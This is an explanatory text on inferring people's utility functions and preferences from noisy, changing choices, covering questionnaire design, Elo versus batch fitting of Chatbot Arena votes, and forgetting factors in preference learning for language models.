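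The evidence supports the claim that some gaps in preferences are the person's own and not just gaps in the learner's knowledge, although nobody knows how common they are outside experiments with gambles and consumer goods. To represent these gaps, Benavoli and colleagues let people keep both options and fit a separate Gaussian process to each utility function. In a simulation with two hidden functions, 100 choices were enough to recover both, up to changes of scale that don't affect the choices. But the program was given the number of functions in advance, which would be unknown with real data.

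They also call the standard way of aligning AI systems "flawed from the start", because annotators usually have to prefer one response to the other. That is too strong if their own model is right, since forced choices would still reveal the ranking under the annotator's average weights. But the learner could not tell trade-offs from errors. A program that mistakes trade-offs for errors will underestimate the person's reliability and be too quick to decide for them.

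## Searching a large space of utility functions

With three flats, the learner has only three utilities to learn, but a housing website may describe flats by ten attributes, such as rent, commute and floor. If each attribute has four levels, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible flats. A tenant who rated one flat a minute, day and night, would need about two years to rate them all. The learner therefore assumes that the utility function has a simpler form, searches only functions of that form, and picks questions that narrow the search quickly.

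### Additive and generalised additive utility

An additive utility function gives each level of each attribute its own number and adds up the ten numbers that apply to a flat:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u₁₀(x₁₀)

The learner then needs at most 40 numbers, or 30 if it sets the worst level of each attribute to zero. A weighted sum of ten scores needs only ten weights, but it assumes that every step up a given attribute's scale adds the same utility.

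Additivity means that a change in one attribute is worth the same whatever the other attributes are. This is doubtful for floors and lifts, because a lift matters more on the fifth floor than on the ground floor. Suppose the tenant's utilities, with everything else equal, are:

| | Lift | No lift |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth floor | 10 | 2 |
| Ground floor | 6 | 6 |

A choice between two lotteries can test whether a tenant's utility function is additive. The first gives an even chance of a fifth-floor flat with a lift or a ground-floor flat without one. The second gives an even chance of a fifth-floor flat without a lift or a ground-floor flat with one. Each floor has a 50% chance in both lotteries, and so does having a lift, so every additive function gives them the same expected utility. This tenant values the first at 8 and the second at 4. Because choices are noisy, the learner has to repeat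 the question. An indifferent tenant would split 10 choices 8–2 or wider about 11% of the time, but would split 20 choices 16–4 or wider only about 1% of the time.

Choices between sure options give a weaker test of additivity. If a tenant with a balcony would pay more rent for a shorter commute, additivity implies that they would make the same trade without a balcony, so a reversal counts against it. But a tenant can pass every test of this kind and still fail the lottery test, for example if the attributes' contributions multiply instead of adding.

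Generalised additive utility adds up numbers for small groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. If floor interacts with both the lift and street noise, the learner can use

u(x) = f(floor, lift) + g(floor, noise) + one term for each of the other seven attributes

This takes 16 + 16 + 28 = 60 numbers. Even a function with a term for each of the 45 possible pairs needs only 720. The form assumes that attributes interact only within groups, so two lotteries have equal expected utility if they give the same probability to every combination of values within each group, even when they combine the groups differently. The learner can test this the same way as simple additivity.

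Sometimes goods can't safely be valued in small groups. In one example in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, an agent bids for four goods, and the user may want the first two together but neither alone. Boutilier gives each of the 16 possible sets of goods its own utility, which is manageable for four goods but not for forty.

### Too narrow or too flexible

More data cannot correct a functional form that is too narrow. In the lift example, the closest additive function assigns 8 to a flat with a lift and 4 to a flat without one, on either floor, so each of the four utilities is wrong by 2.

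If a utility function's assumed form is too flexible, it fits past choices without predicting future ones. Economists often assume only that utility is increasing and concave. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra showed in 2006 that this assumption is not enough to learn to predict purchases. According to *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014), their result means that the learner would need infinitely many observations.

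No fixed number of purchases guarantees accurate predictions for every pattern of prices. Suppose a thousand budget lines each touch a smooth indifference curve, which joins bundles of equal utility, at a different point. Near the point where a line touches the curve, the bundles on that line are too expensive under all the other budgets. On each line, a shopper could therefore buy slightly more of either good than at that point without ever revealing a preference between two purchases. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of such choices satisfy GARP, the consistency test for purchases, so the first 999 purchases don't help predict which good the shopper will buy slightly more of on the last line. Estimates may still approach the truth eventually under favourable conditions.

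*Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) restricts the form of the utility function. It gives fast algorithms for linear utility and for utility that is a sum of concave functions, one for each good, whose slopes can't change too quickly. The number of purchases these algorithms need grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Even a restricted form of utility function leaves too many candidates to check one by one. A grid with nine values for each of nine parameters has 387 million points. The usual solution is Monte Carlo sampling, in which the learner evaluates only randomly drawn parameter values. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared a full grid with a particle filter, which keeps a much smaller weighted sample and updates the weights after each choice. In simulations with one to nine parameters, the two methods' estimates always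 correlated above 0.993, and the particle filter was usually orders of magnitude faster.

Suppose the learner samples sets of ten weights that add up to 1. If it draws ten numbers between 0 and 1 and divides them by their total, too many of the samples will be near equal weights, as Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*. Taking the negative logarithm of each number before dividing makes the samples uniform. A fixed sample can also run out. If each answer rules out half the samples, 10,000 of them shrink to about one after 13 answers, so the learner has to draw new ones near those that remain.

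### Searching over forms

Researchers can also use the data to select the form of the utility function. Stanley and colleagues did this for social preferences, or how people value other people's payoffs. Each of their 73 students repeatedly chose between two ways of paying themselves and another player, and at other times predicted the other player's choices. The four payoffs in each question were random whole numbers from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible questions. Students had eight seconds to respond.

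The researchers defined 17 on/off settings, such as whether to include a term for inequality or an exponent on payoffs. The meaningful combinations gave 526 forms. They fitted each form to each student and ranked the forms by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better:

BIC = k × ln(n) + 2 × (negative log-likelihood)

Here k is the number of parameters and n the number of responses. The penalty k × ln(n) is there to stop larger forms from winning merely because they can fit more noise. The winner has seven parameters, the letters a to d and p to r:

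u = a(own gain)ᵖ + b(other's gain)^q − c(amount behind)ʳ − d(amount ahead)ʳ

In the winning form, the gains are relative to the option the student turned down, and the last two terms compare the two players' payoffs. Because the gains depend on the alternative, an option has no fixed utility, so the form can produce cyclic preferences, which an ordinary utility function cannot. None of the six best-known forms from earlier research ranked higher than 255th.

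The penalty also looks too small. The published scores include a penalty of about 62 points for the winning form, which is right if all the students share seven parameters, but each student had their own seven. If the penalty counts every student's parameters and uses the roughly 94 responses per student that the scores imply, each extra parameter per student adds about 332 points across the group. The seven-parameter form then scores about 7,370. The best three-parameter form, which combines a student's own payoff with a dislike of being behind or ahead, scores about 6,520, which is lower and therefore better. With a hierarchical model, the best form would probably be something in between.

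The recovery tests are another reason for caution. Stanley and colleagues simulated people with known parameters, gave each 60 questions, and correlated the estimates with the true values. The correlation was 0.97 for the best one-parameter form, 0.63 for the seven-parameter form and 0.44 for the best nine-parameter form. Within the seven-parameter form, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.86 for the weights on a person's own payoff and the other player's, but below 0.4 for two of the exponents. When the researchers allowed two forms instead of one, a second form fitted 37 of the 73 students better. That form measures payoffs as gains or losses relative to 3, the middle payoff.

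When a researcher searches many functional forms, the best score is likely to be partly luck. Suppose 526 forms all predict 80% of choices in the long run, and the researcher tests each on 100 choices. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so if the forms' errors were independent, the best form would appear to predict about 92%. Real forms resemble one another, so the exaggeration is smaller, but the researcher should still measure the winner's accuracy on choices not used in the search.

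Another approach is to fit one very flexible function and restrict its shape. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) does this for purchases with an algorithm called PEARL. The utility function is a neural network whose structure forces it to be increasing and concave. For each purchase, PEARL finds the cheapest bundle that has at least as much utility under the current function as the bundle the shopper bought. If the shopper maximises that function, no such bundle can cost less than they spent. PEARL therefore adjusts the network to reduce the gap between the cheapest bundle's cost and the shopper's spending.

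The shopper who bought 2 units of one good and 4 of another at prices 1 and 2 spent 10. If the current function is √(ab), where a and b are the quantities, the bundle (4,2) has the same utility and costs 8, so the gap is 2. The function a^0.2 × b^0.8 closes the gap, because under it (2,4) is the best bundle for a budget of 10.

Grześkiewicz tested PEARL on 160 simulated purchases of two goods, generated without noise by a function of this kind. She held back a fifth of them to measure the error in predicted quantities.

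| Form fitted | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| The true formula, with unknown exponents | 0.002 |
| Concave networks, three versions | 0.009 to 0.340 |
| Unrestricted networks, two versions | 15.1 and 24.3 |

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly here because the simulated shopper satisfied it. The comparison is also biased in the restriction's favor, since PEARL's method of finding the cheapest bundle relies on concavity and may fail without it. Real purchases would be a harder test because they can violate GARP, in which case PEARL has to adjust the data before fitting a utility function.

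### Choosing the next question

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to rely on the choices already available. The simplest strategy is to halve the feasible set with each question. If the answers are always right, 20 such questions are enough to find one function among 1,048,576.

When answers are noisy, a question that splits the learner's beliefs evenly can be a poor one to ask. Suppose the learner believes that flats A and B differ in utility by 0.2, with even odds on which is better. It sees an 80% chance that A is better than C by 3, and a 20% chance that C is better than A by 3. It also believes that flats D and E differ by 3, with even odds on which is better, but is certain that both are far worse than A. These beliefs are independent, and the tenant follows the logit rule with a precision of 1.

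| Question | Split of probability | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Gain in the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50–50 | 55% | 0.007 bits | 0.01 |
| A or C? | 80–20 | 95% | 0.50 bits | 0.46 |
| D or E? | 50–50 | 95% | 0.72 bits | 0 |

Halving can't distinguish the first question from the third. But the answer to "A or B?" is almost a coin toss, because the two flats are so close under every candidate function. The learner can allow for this by calculating the expected information:

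information = H(overall chance of picking the first flat) − average of H(that chance under each candidate)

where H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how unpredictable an answer is. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the part that is due to the tenant's own noise. For "A or C?", the overall chance of picking A is 77%, so the information is 0.775 − 0.275 = 0.50 bits.

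By this measure "D or E?" is the best question, although the answer can't affect which flat the learner recommends. The learner should instead calculate the expected value of information, which is the average utility of the best decision after the answer minus the utility of the best decision now. There is a 23% chance that the tenant picks C over A, which would raise the probability that C really is better to 83%. Switching to C would then gain 2.0 on average, so the expected gain from asking is 0.23 × 2.0, or about 0.46. The learner asks a question only if this gain outweighs the tenant's time and effort.

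Searching through every possible question this way can be slow. In 2010, Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier found that if the tenant answers without error, the best set of options to ask about is also the best shortlist to offer, meaning the set from which the tenant's pick would have the highest expected utility. The learner can therefore save time by looking for a good shortlist and asking the tenant to choose from it.

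Looking only one question ahead can still fail. In an example from *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, six outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and the other four are worth about 0.05 each, but which pair the user loves is initially unknown. The program can choose a gamble between any two neighbours or a safe outcome worth 0.75. If it asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, two pairs remain possible, and the best gamble is worth ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.725, which is less than the safe outcome. No single answer changes the decision, so a program that looks one step ahead asks nothing. But three well-chosen questions always identify the right pair if the answers are correct, which raises the result to 0.95. Subtracting 0.02 for each question still leaves 0.89, so asking is worthwhile.

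Boutilier therefore treats the interview as a planning problem in which the user's utility function is hidden and each action is either a question or a final decision. In his experiments, the program did most of the calculation in advance, which took several hours for a problem with four outcomes. It could then choose each question in hundredths of a second. Because it only approximated the value of future questions, it sometimes repeated questions or asked for information it already had.

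### What given comparisons leave open

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik prove in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that being able to choose the questions matters even when utility is a weighted sum. They distinguish the goal of predicting which option is better in new pairs of the same kind from that of estimating the weights.

Without noise, a learner can learn to predict choices from comparisons that someone else selected. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to the number of weights and to 1/ε, where ε is the share of wrong predictions it can tolerate. But the same data may leave the weights almost unknown. Suppose a tenant's utility for a flat is w × location + (1 − w) × cheapness, with both scores between 0 and 1. In every pair on a rental website, one flat is 1 point better on location and the other is at most 0.5 points better on cheapness.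 Any tenant with w above ⅓ always chooses the better location. The learner can predict all these choices without knowing whether w is 0.4 or 0.9, but tenants with those two weights would disagree if the website offered a small gain in location against a large saving.

A learner that designs its own pairs can vary the trade-off until the tenant's choice switches, halving the range of possible values of w with each question. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner can estimate the weights efficiently in this way, with or without noise. They assume that it can ask about any pair, which is easy with hypothetical flats but harder with real ones.

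Noise makes even prediction hard in the worst case. If every comparison is between two nearly equal options, the person's choices are almost random, and the learner needs many of them to tell which option the person prefers. If the tenant picks the better flat 51% of the time, the learner needs about 6,800 answers to get the order right with 95% confidence. At 50.1%, it needs about 680,000. Ge and colleagues show that efficient prediction is possible despite the noise when such near-ties are rare enough and the options are well spread out.

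Noise can also help a learner estimate the weights. The same work cites an earlier result that if choices follow the logit rule and the comparisons vary in every direction, a learner can estimate all the weights efficiently from given data. In the website example, a tenant with w = 0.4 would make more reversals than one with w = 0.9, so a learner could tell them apart by their reversal rates.

### How one wrong answer misleads a questionnaire

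An adaptive questionnaire uses each answer to choose the next question, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In the earlier example of a tenant whose utility for flat B was 0.4, one wrong answer led the learner to search only above 0.5, and ten correct answers could not undo the error. Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Rosanna Garcia described this problem in 2007 for market research questionnaires that repeatedly narrow a set of possible preferences. To address it, they built the chance of a wrong answer into both the estimates and the choice of questions.

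Suppose the learner in that example assumes that 10% of answers are wrong. After the mistaken first answer, it gives a 90% probability to values of u(B) above 0.5 and 10% to values below. Each later question tests the value that splits the probability in half. The next three questions test 0.72, 0.60 and 0.53, and the tenant answers them all correctly. The probability that u(B) is below 0.5 has then risen to 58%, so the learner has recovered from the mistake without repeating the first question. Its next question tests 0.43.

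Computing a full posterior can be slow when a user is waiting for the next question. Escamocher and colleagues propose a simpler method. The learner draws a large sample of possible weights and counts how many of the user's answers each one contradicts. It keeps those with the fewest contradictions, plus any within a small margin of that number, and asks about options that they rank differently. It stops when all the remaining weights rank the same option first.

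Their analysis shows how quickly this corrects errors. Suppose the user answers wrongly with probability ρ, and a false set of weights disagrees with the true ones on K of the questions. On average, the false weights contradict K(1 − 2ρ) more answers than the true ones do, with a standard deviation of 2√(Kρ(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.1 and K = 10, the average is 8 more answers, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The false weights fit the answers at least as well as the true ones only if five or more of the ten answers are wrong, which happens about 0.2% of the time. A learner that rejected any weights contradicted by even one of the ten answers would reject the true weights 65% of the time.

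Assuming a constant error rate is optimistic. As a questionnaire narrows down a person's preferences, it asks about options that are closer and closer in utility, and people make the most errors on close pairs. The learner may face error rates near 50% in its last questions even if the first ones were easy. A model such as the logit rule accounts for this, and the learner can also use it to judge when further questions of the same kind are no longer worth asking.

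### Learning attitudes to risk from clicks

*IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) infers a person's attitude to risk without asking explicit questions, using the order in which they click on products with uncertain results, such as shares. It treats products clicked earlier as preferred to those clicked later, and all clicked products as preferred to those the person ignored. The program learns one utility function for returns instead of a separate score for each share, so it can evaluate a new share immediately. Rounding returns to the nearest percentage point keeps the function small.

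After each list of products, the program finds the utility function that fits the new clicks and is closest to its previous estimate. If clicks may be wrong, it lets the function violate them at a penalty. It then picks the next products at random so that it keeps learning about all of them, but gives higher probabilities to those it rates highly.

Wei and Liu tested the program on a simulated investor with a known utility function, using the monthly returns of 463 large American companies from 2022 to April 2026. The program showed 580 lists of eight shares. In the runs with errors, each click sequence had a 30% or 50% chance of containing an error, which swapped two clicks, added a click or removed a click. The table gives the average distance, over all the lists and 15 runs, between a share's position in the program's list and its position in the investor's true ranking of all 463.

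| Chance of a faulty click sequence | 0% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's eight highest-rated shares | 0.9 places | 2.1 places | 2.3 places |
| The eight shares it showed | 6.2 places | 14.1 places | 15.6 places |

The program's ratings remained accurate despite errors, whereas a method that learned a separate score for each share was off by 52 places even without them, partly because old scores become outdated when returns change. But the lists the investor actually saw were more than twice as far off with errors as without them. The top eight from a fixed rule that weighs average return against variance, and learns nothing from clicks, was off by 14.7 places, about the same as those lists.

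The lists also got worse over time when there were errors, even as the ratings improved. With a 50% chance of error, the average distance was 9.7 places over the first 200 lists and 15.6 over all 580. This may be because faulty clicks flatten the estimated utility function. Flattening brings the shares' ratings closer together, without necessarily changing their order, so the program's random choices spread over more shares.

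The penalties may contribute to the problem. Wei and Liu give a click more weight when the current estimate puts the two products far apart, because such products should be easy to distinguish. But the weight is the same whether the click fits the estimate or not, so an accidental click on a share that the investor strongly dislikes gets more weight than a careful choice between two similar shares.

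## Handling the order in which choices arrive

Wei and Liu's program revises its estimate after each list of shares, so the same clicks in a different order could produce a different utility function. Order can also matter because the person's preferences change during data collection, or because earlier questions influence later answers. An algorithm that ignores order gives the same estimate whatever order the clicks arrive in, but if the person's preferences changed, it would average the old ones with the new.

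### Elo ratings and the order of the data

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, is an example of sequential learning: the learner updates its estimate after each choice without refitting the earlier ones. Each option has a rating R, and the learner predicts the chance that the person picks A over B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

This is the logit rule on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If the person picks A, A gains K(1 − E) points and B loses the same number, where K is the step size. If the person picks B, B gains KE points and A loses the same number.

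In data set 1, the tenant picked A over B eight times out of ten. Suppose both flats start with equal ratings and K is 32.

| Method and order | Final lead of A | Predicted chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, eight As and then two Bs | 98 points | 64% |
| Elo, two Bs and then eight As | 160 points | 72% |
| Batch logit fit, either order | 241 points | 80% |

After eight As, Elo predicts a 75% chance of another A, so the first B reduces the lead by 48 points and the second by 44. If the Bs come first, the eight As that follow make up the loss. All 45 possible orders give a lead between 98 and 160 points. Even the highest is well below 241, because the ratings start equal and ten steps are too few to reach it.

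Batch learning fits all the choices together. The log-likelihood is a sum with one term per choice, so the order of the choices doesn't affect it. A Bayesian learner can also avoid order effects while processing choices one at a time, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same posterior. Elo is sensitive to order because it stores only one number per option and doesn't track how much evidence supports that number, so the thousandth comparison can move a rating as far as the first.

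As a result, Elo ratings never settle. Even if the tenant keeps picking A 80% of the time, A's lead fluctuates with a standard deviation of roughly 75 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that each Elo update is a small, noisy step towards a higher likelihood, so a larger K makes the ratings adapt faster but adds noise. Reducing K to 4 lowers the standard deviation to about 26 points, but the ratings take about eight times as long to respond to a real change.

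### Why Chatbot Arena replaced Elo

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, tested how much the order of human comparisons affects language models' Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and shuffled the same outcomes into different orders. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time, but ratings from a single order were unreliable when the win rate was close to 50%. At a win rate of 55%, the better model should lead by only 35 points. With a K-factor of 32, random fluctuations would put the worse model ahead about a third of the time.

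Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 orderings of the choices. But in their simulations with three models and a K of 1, these averages still ranked two models in the wrong order in two of the four scenarios. A K of 1 probably made the updates too small to move the ratings far enough from their equal starting values. With a K of 16, the averages gave the right ranking in all four.

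*Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the voting website, describes similar difficulties. LMSYS had tried to find a K that kept ratings stable but let new models rise quickly, and eventually averaged Elo ratings over 1,000 orderings of the votes. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, it switched to fitting a logit model to all the votes at once, and called it the Bradley–Terry model.

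LMSYS gave two reasons why Elo suits chess better than language models. Chess players improve or decline, so their recent games should count for more, whereas most of the models on the website stayed the same. Elo also lets people calculate ratings separately around the world, but LMSYS had all the votes in one place. Fitting all the votes at once produced almost the same ranking as the averaged Elo ratings, with confidence intervals that better reflected the number of votes for each model.

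*SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, also uses a batch fit because Elo can be sensitive to order. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports Elo ratings but adds a batch fit for the same reason. LMArena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, uses a batch fit for its leaderboards too, as described in *Arena-Rank*.

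A batch fit can mislead if the options change. LMSYS had pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152, so a pooled rating would have been inaccurate for both. To check whether the voters or their questions had changed instead, LMSYS brought back the older version and collected new votes. After 1,000 new votes, the older version was still performing well.

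Changes in users' tasks can also distort a batch ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a website where these tasks changed between two phases. When some models retired after the first phase, the batch fit ranked the models completely differently than when every model stayed. A retired model's score reflects only the old tasks, so it will be too low if the model would have done well on the new ones.

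A close ranking can still be fragile when it comes from a batch fit, which ignores the order of the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) finds that removing a small fraction of the votes from such a fit can change the top of the ranking.

### Telling a change of mind from a mistake

Hansen and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a person's later choices might conflict with earlier ones. In drift, the person's utilities change gradually. In what they call a fluctuation, many utilities jump at once. With noise, the utilities stay the same but an outside error corrupts the record, such as a choice entered incorrectly in a database. A slip by the person has much the same effect.

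The learner should delete different choices depending on whether the tenant changed their mind or made mistakes. Suppose the tenant picks A eight times and then B twice. If the tenant has changed their mind, the eight older choices are out of date and the learner should delete them. If the two B choices were mistakes, the learner should delete those instead.

The order is some evidence that the tenant changed their mind. If the tenant's preferences and error rate had stayed the same, the two Bs would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the ten choices, and they would be the last two in only one of 45 arrangements. But a learner that checks many pairs for changes at many different times will find some patterns like this by chance.

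Repeating questions over several days provides better evidence, because drift produces more reversals as time passes, while simple error produces as many after ten minutes as after ten days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

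Participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the patients' advantages conflicted. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logit model to each participant's choices in each session. The more time passed between two sessions, the less a participant's two models agreed. Because each model was fitted to only 60 choices, the models would have disagreed somewhat even if nothing had changed, but error that stayed constant across sessions doesn't explain why the disagreement grew with time.

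Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others changed without a clear pattern. For participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, prediction error was 5–16% higher than for stable participants and increased over time. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection but not those that come from tiredness, and that it is hard to tell the two apart from choices alone.

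Some preferences appear to change only because the model lacks relevant information. Hansen and colleagues give the example of a footballer who gradually plays more aggressively because he is getting fitter. A learner that doesn't record fitness infers that his preferences are drifting, although his utilities for each situation may not have changed. Similarly, a tenant who starts choosing flats near a different station may simply have a new job.

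### Rules for deleting and relaxing old choices

A learner that keeps a feasible set notices a conflict when no utility function satisfies all the constraints. Under the rule that Hansen and colleagues call "Always Guilty", it then deletes the oldest constraint, checks again, and continues until the feasible set is no longer empty. Suppose the tenant makes these choices, in this order:

1. Flat D over flat E
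2. A over B
3. B over C
4. C over A

The fourth choice completes a cycle. "Always Guilty" first deletes the choice of D over E, but the cycle remains until it also deletes the choice of A over B. The learner loses its information about D and E, although neither flat was part of the cycle. The argument for the rule is that if the choice of A over B is out of date, any older choice probably is too.

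"Innocent Until Proven Guilty" tries to delete only constraints that contribute to the conflict. When the feasible set is empty, the largest sphere has a radius of zero, but the linear programme still returns a centre. The learner deletes constraints whose two sides are equal at that point, one at a time and oldest first, until a sphere fits. In the example, it would ideally delete only the choice of A over B.

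However, the programme may return the trivial utility function as the centre. When the learner has seen all of a person's decisions, or has filled in the missing ones, that function lies on the edge of every constraint, so the choice of D over E counts as guilty along with all the others. Hansen and colleagues therefore didn't use the rule with their two newer methods, which fill in missing decisions. They report that in an earlier project the two rules performed equally well under drift, but "Always Guilty" recovered faster from sudden changes.

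Instead of deleting a constraint, the learner can weaken it as it ages. If the tenant accepts flat B over an even chance of A or C, the constraint is

u(B) − ½u(A) − ½u(C) ≥ 0

After each new observation, the learner shrinks the negative coefficients by a tenth of their original size. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the constraint at first requires u(B) to be at least 0.5. This minimum falls to 0.45 after one new observation and 0.25 after five. After ten, the constraint excludes nothing and the learner deletes it.

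Adding a growing constant to the left-hand side would be simpler, but because the unit of utility is arbitrary, the learner could then satisfy the weakened constraint by making the utilities tiny, whatever their order. Shrinking the coefficients avoids this because the constraint still depends only on the ratios between utilities.

If noise is the only expected problem, the learner looks for a single observation whose removal resolves the conflict. The newest observation is the obvious candidate because the data were consistent until it arrived, but an early error can go unnoticed until a correct choice contradicts it. Hansen and colleagues therefore start the search with the oldest observation for the first few conflicts and with the newest after that.

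### The Aalborg simulations

Hansen and colleagues tested these rules in a 2005 student project at Aalborg University. Their supervisor was Thomas Nielsen, who worked with Jensen to develop the two algorithms for inconsistent behaviour. They simulated an agent that made two decisions in an uncertain environment with 25 utilities. They ran each test ten times with 200 observations, of which the learner used at most the latest 100.

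The experiment compared FLUF, which relaxes the constraints when it hasn't seen every decision, with two methods that fill in the missing decisions. Utility Iteration fills them in using its current estimate of the utilities, and Imputing by Comparison looks for similar decisions the agent has already made. The table gives the expected utility of the decisions each method predicted, judged by the agent's true utilities. A perfect prediction scores 1.

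| Simulated agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed utilities | FLUF reached 0.98 after 22 observations, and the newer methods 0.99 after 32–34 |
| Steady drift in one direction | All three settled between 0.92 and 0.96 after about 80 observations |
| Drift within 20% of the original utilities | All three stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 after the first 20 observations |
| One sudden change after 100 observations | FLUF took 30 observations to return to 0.98, and the newer methods recovered faster |
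| Repeated sudden changes | FLUF fell to 0.64 after the first change, then recovered to 0.96 before the next |
| 5% of observations noisy | The newer methods reached 0.99 after about 40 observations |

All three methods did worst when the drift had no fixed direction or limits. When utilities drifted or jumped repeatedly, the learner kept only about ten observations on average and never more than 35, so it usually relied on very recent behaviour.

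Gradual relaxation made little difference when the agent's utilities drifted within limits. When the utilities changed suddenly once, relaxation lowered scores by about 0.02 before the change but sped up the recovery. Scores fell to around 0.83 at the change and returned to 0.96 within five observations, probably because the older constraints were already weak. With repeated changes, FLUF averaged 0.86 with relaxation and 0.80 without it, although its lowest scores were worse with relaxation.

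The rule for noise helped modestly. After the first 27 observations, Utility Iteration scored about 0.99 with the rule and between 0.97 and 0.99 without it. Each noisy observation had three randomly chosen details replaced with random values. Some of these values may have matched the originals, so some noisy observations were harmless.

The main limitation is that the learner knew in advance which kind of problem to expect. Hansen and colleagues never combined noise with changing utilities. They suggest blaming new observations until conflicts become more frequent than the expected rate of noise, then blaming old ones, but they didn't test this. A learner would need such a rule for human choices, because people slip or waver far more often than 5% of the time. If a tenant with fixed preferences slipped on one choice in ten, "Always Guilty" would repeatedly delete good data.

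### Forgetting factors

A learner with a choice model doesn't have to decide which choices are guilty. It can give every choice a weight that shrinks with age, and maximise

the sum over all choices of γ^age × ln P(choice)

Here age is the number of choices the person has made since the one being weighted, and γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this is an ordinary batch fit. With γ = 0.9, a choice loses 10% of its weight each time a new one arrives.

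For the ten choices between A and B, setting γ to 0.9 changes the fitted utility gap from 1.39 to 0.89 if the two choices of B come last, and to 1.94 if they come first. The estimate now depends on order, as it does with Elo, but γ sets exactly how quickly old evidence fades, and equal starting ratings no longer pull the estimated gap toward zero.

Giving older choices less weight wastes information when the person's preferences have not changed. With γ = 0.9, even an endless record is only about as informative as 19 equally weighted choices. The learner can select γ by trying several values and checking which best predicts each choice from the ones before it. If preferences are stable, values close to 1 should predict best.

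Researchers have also given older choices less weight when training language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on recorded choices between responses without first fitting a separate reward model. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adds a forgetting factor to DPO, so that a choice's influence on training falls exponentially with its age. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports that exponentially down-weighting old preference data guarantees a limit on regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result), whereas standard DPO degrades when preferences drift.

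Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from a trusted starting point. As *Controllable AI* notes, this penalty limits how far the model can follow a bad reward, but it does not update an outdated reward. Developers need either a forgetting factor or new choices to do that.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when developers collect new choices and retrain the reward model, the reward keeps changing and a feedback loop forms between the model and its evaluator. Annotators in the second round judge responses from a model that the first round helped to train. If the fitted utilities change, the developer can't immediately tell whether the annotators' preferences changed or only the responses they saw.

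Repeating the same comparisons over time helps to separate these explanations. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes between models that did not change from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters saw two anonymous responses and could pick one, call a tie or reject both as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a typical level of around 17%. The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address over time, so new, stricter voters are unlikely to be the only cause.

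But the relative judgements were stable. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the better model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend. The gap in utility between the responses stayed about the same, while the utility a response needed to be acceptable rose. A learner that uses only the choices between responses would miss this rise, and one that uses ratings of "good" and "bad" could mistake it for a decline in the models.

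To correct for such a change, the researchers estimated how strict voters were each month from votes on other models, and subtracted that estimate from the votes on the model in question. This reduced the average monthly rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points. The correction only works for changes that affect all models alike, so it would not correct for voters who had come to prefer shorter answers.

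### How earlier questions affect later answers

One question can change how a person sees the next, even if their preferences stay fixed. A rent of €900 may seem low after a flat for €1,500 and high after one for €600. If researchers repeat a question after a different one each time, effects like this could cause some of the reversals that they usually attribute to error.

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, directly tested whether the preceding questions affect people's choices. In their first experiment, 155 people chose between the same 50 pairs of gambles four times. The first and third rounds had the same order, and the second and fourth had another. If the preceding questions mattered, people should have been more consistent between rounds with the same order, but matching the order made no difference.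 On average, two answers to the same question matched 80.7% of the time.

Rounds with the same order were always two apart in that experiment, which could have hidden an effect. A second experiment with 28 people avoided this problem by varying the sequence of rounds over three sessions, with 12 repeats of each question. The data again favoured no effect, by odds of about 200 to 1. Similarly, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that seeing stronger models in one Chatbot Arena comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next.

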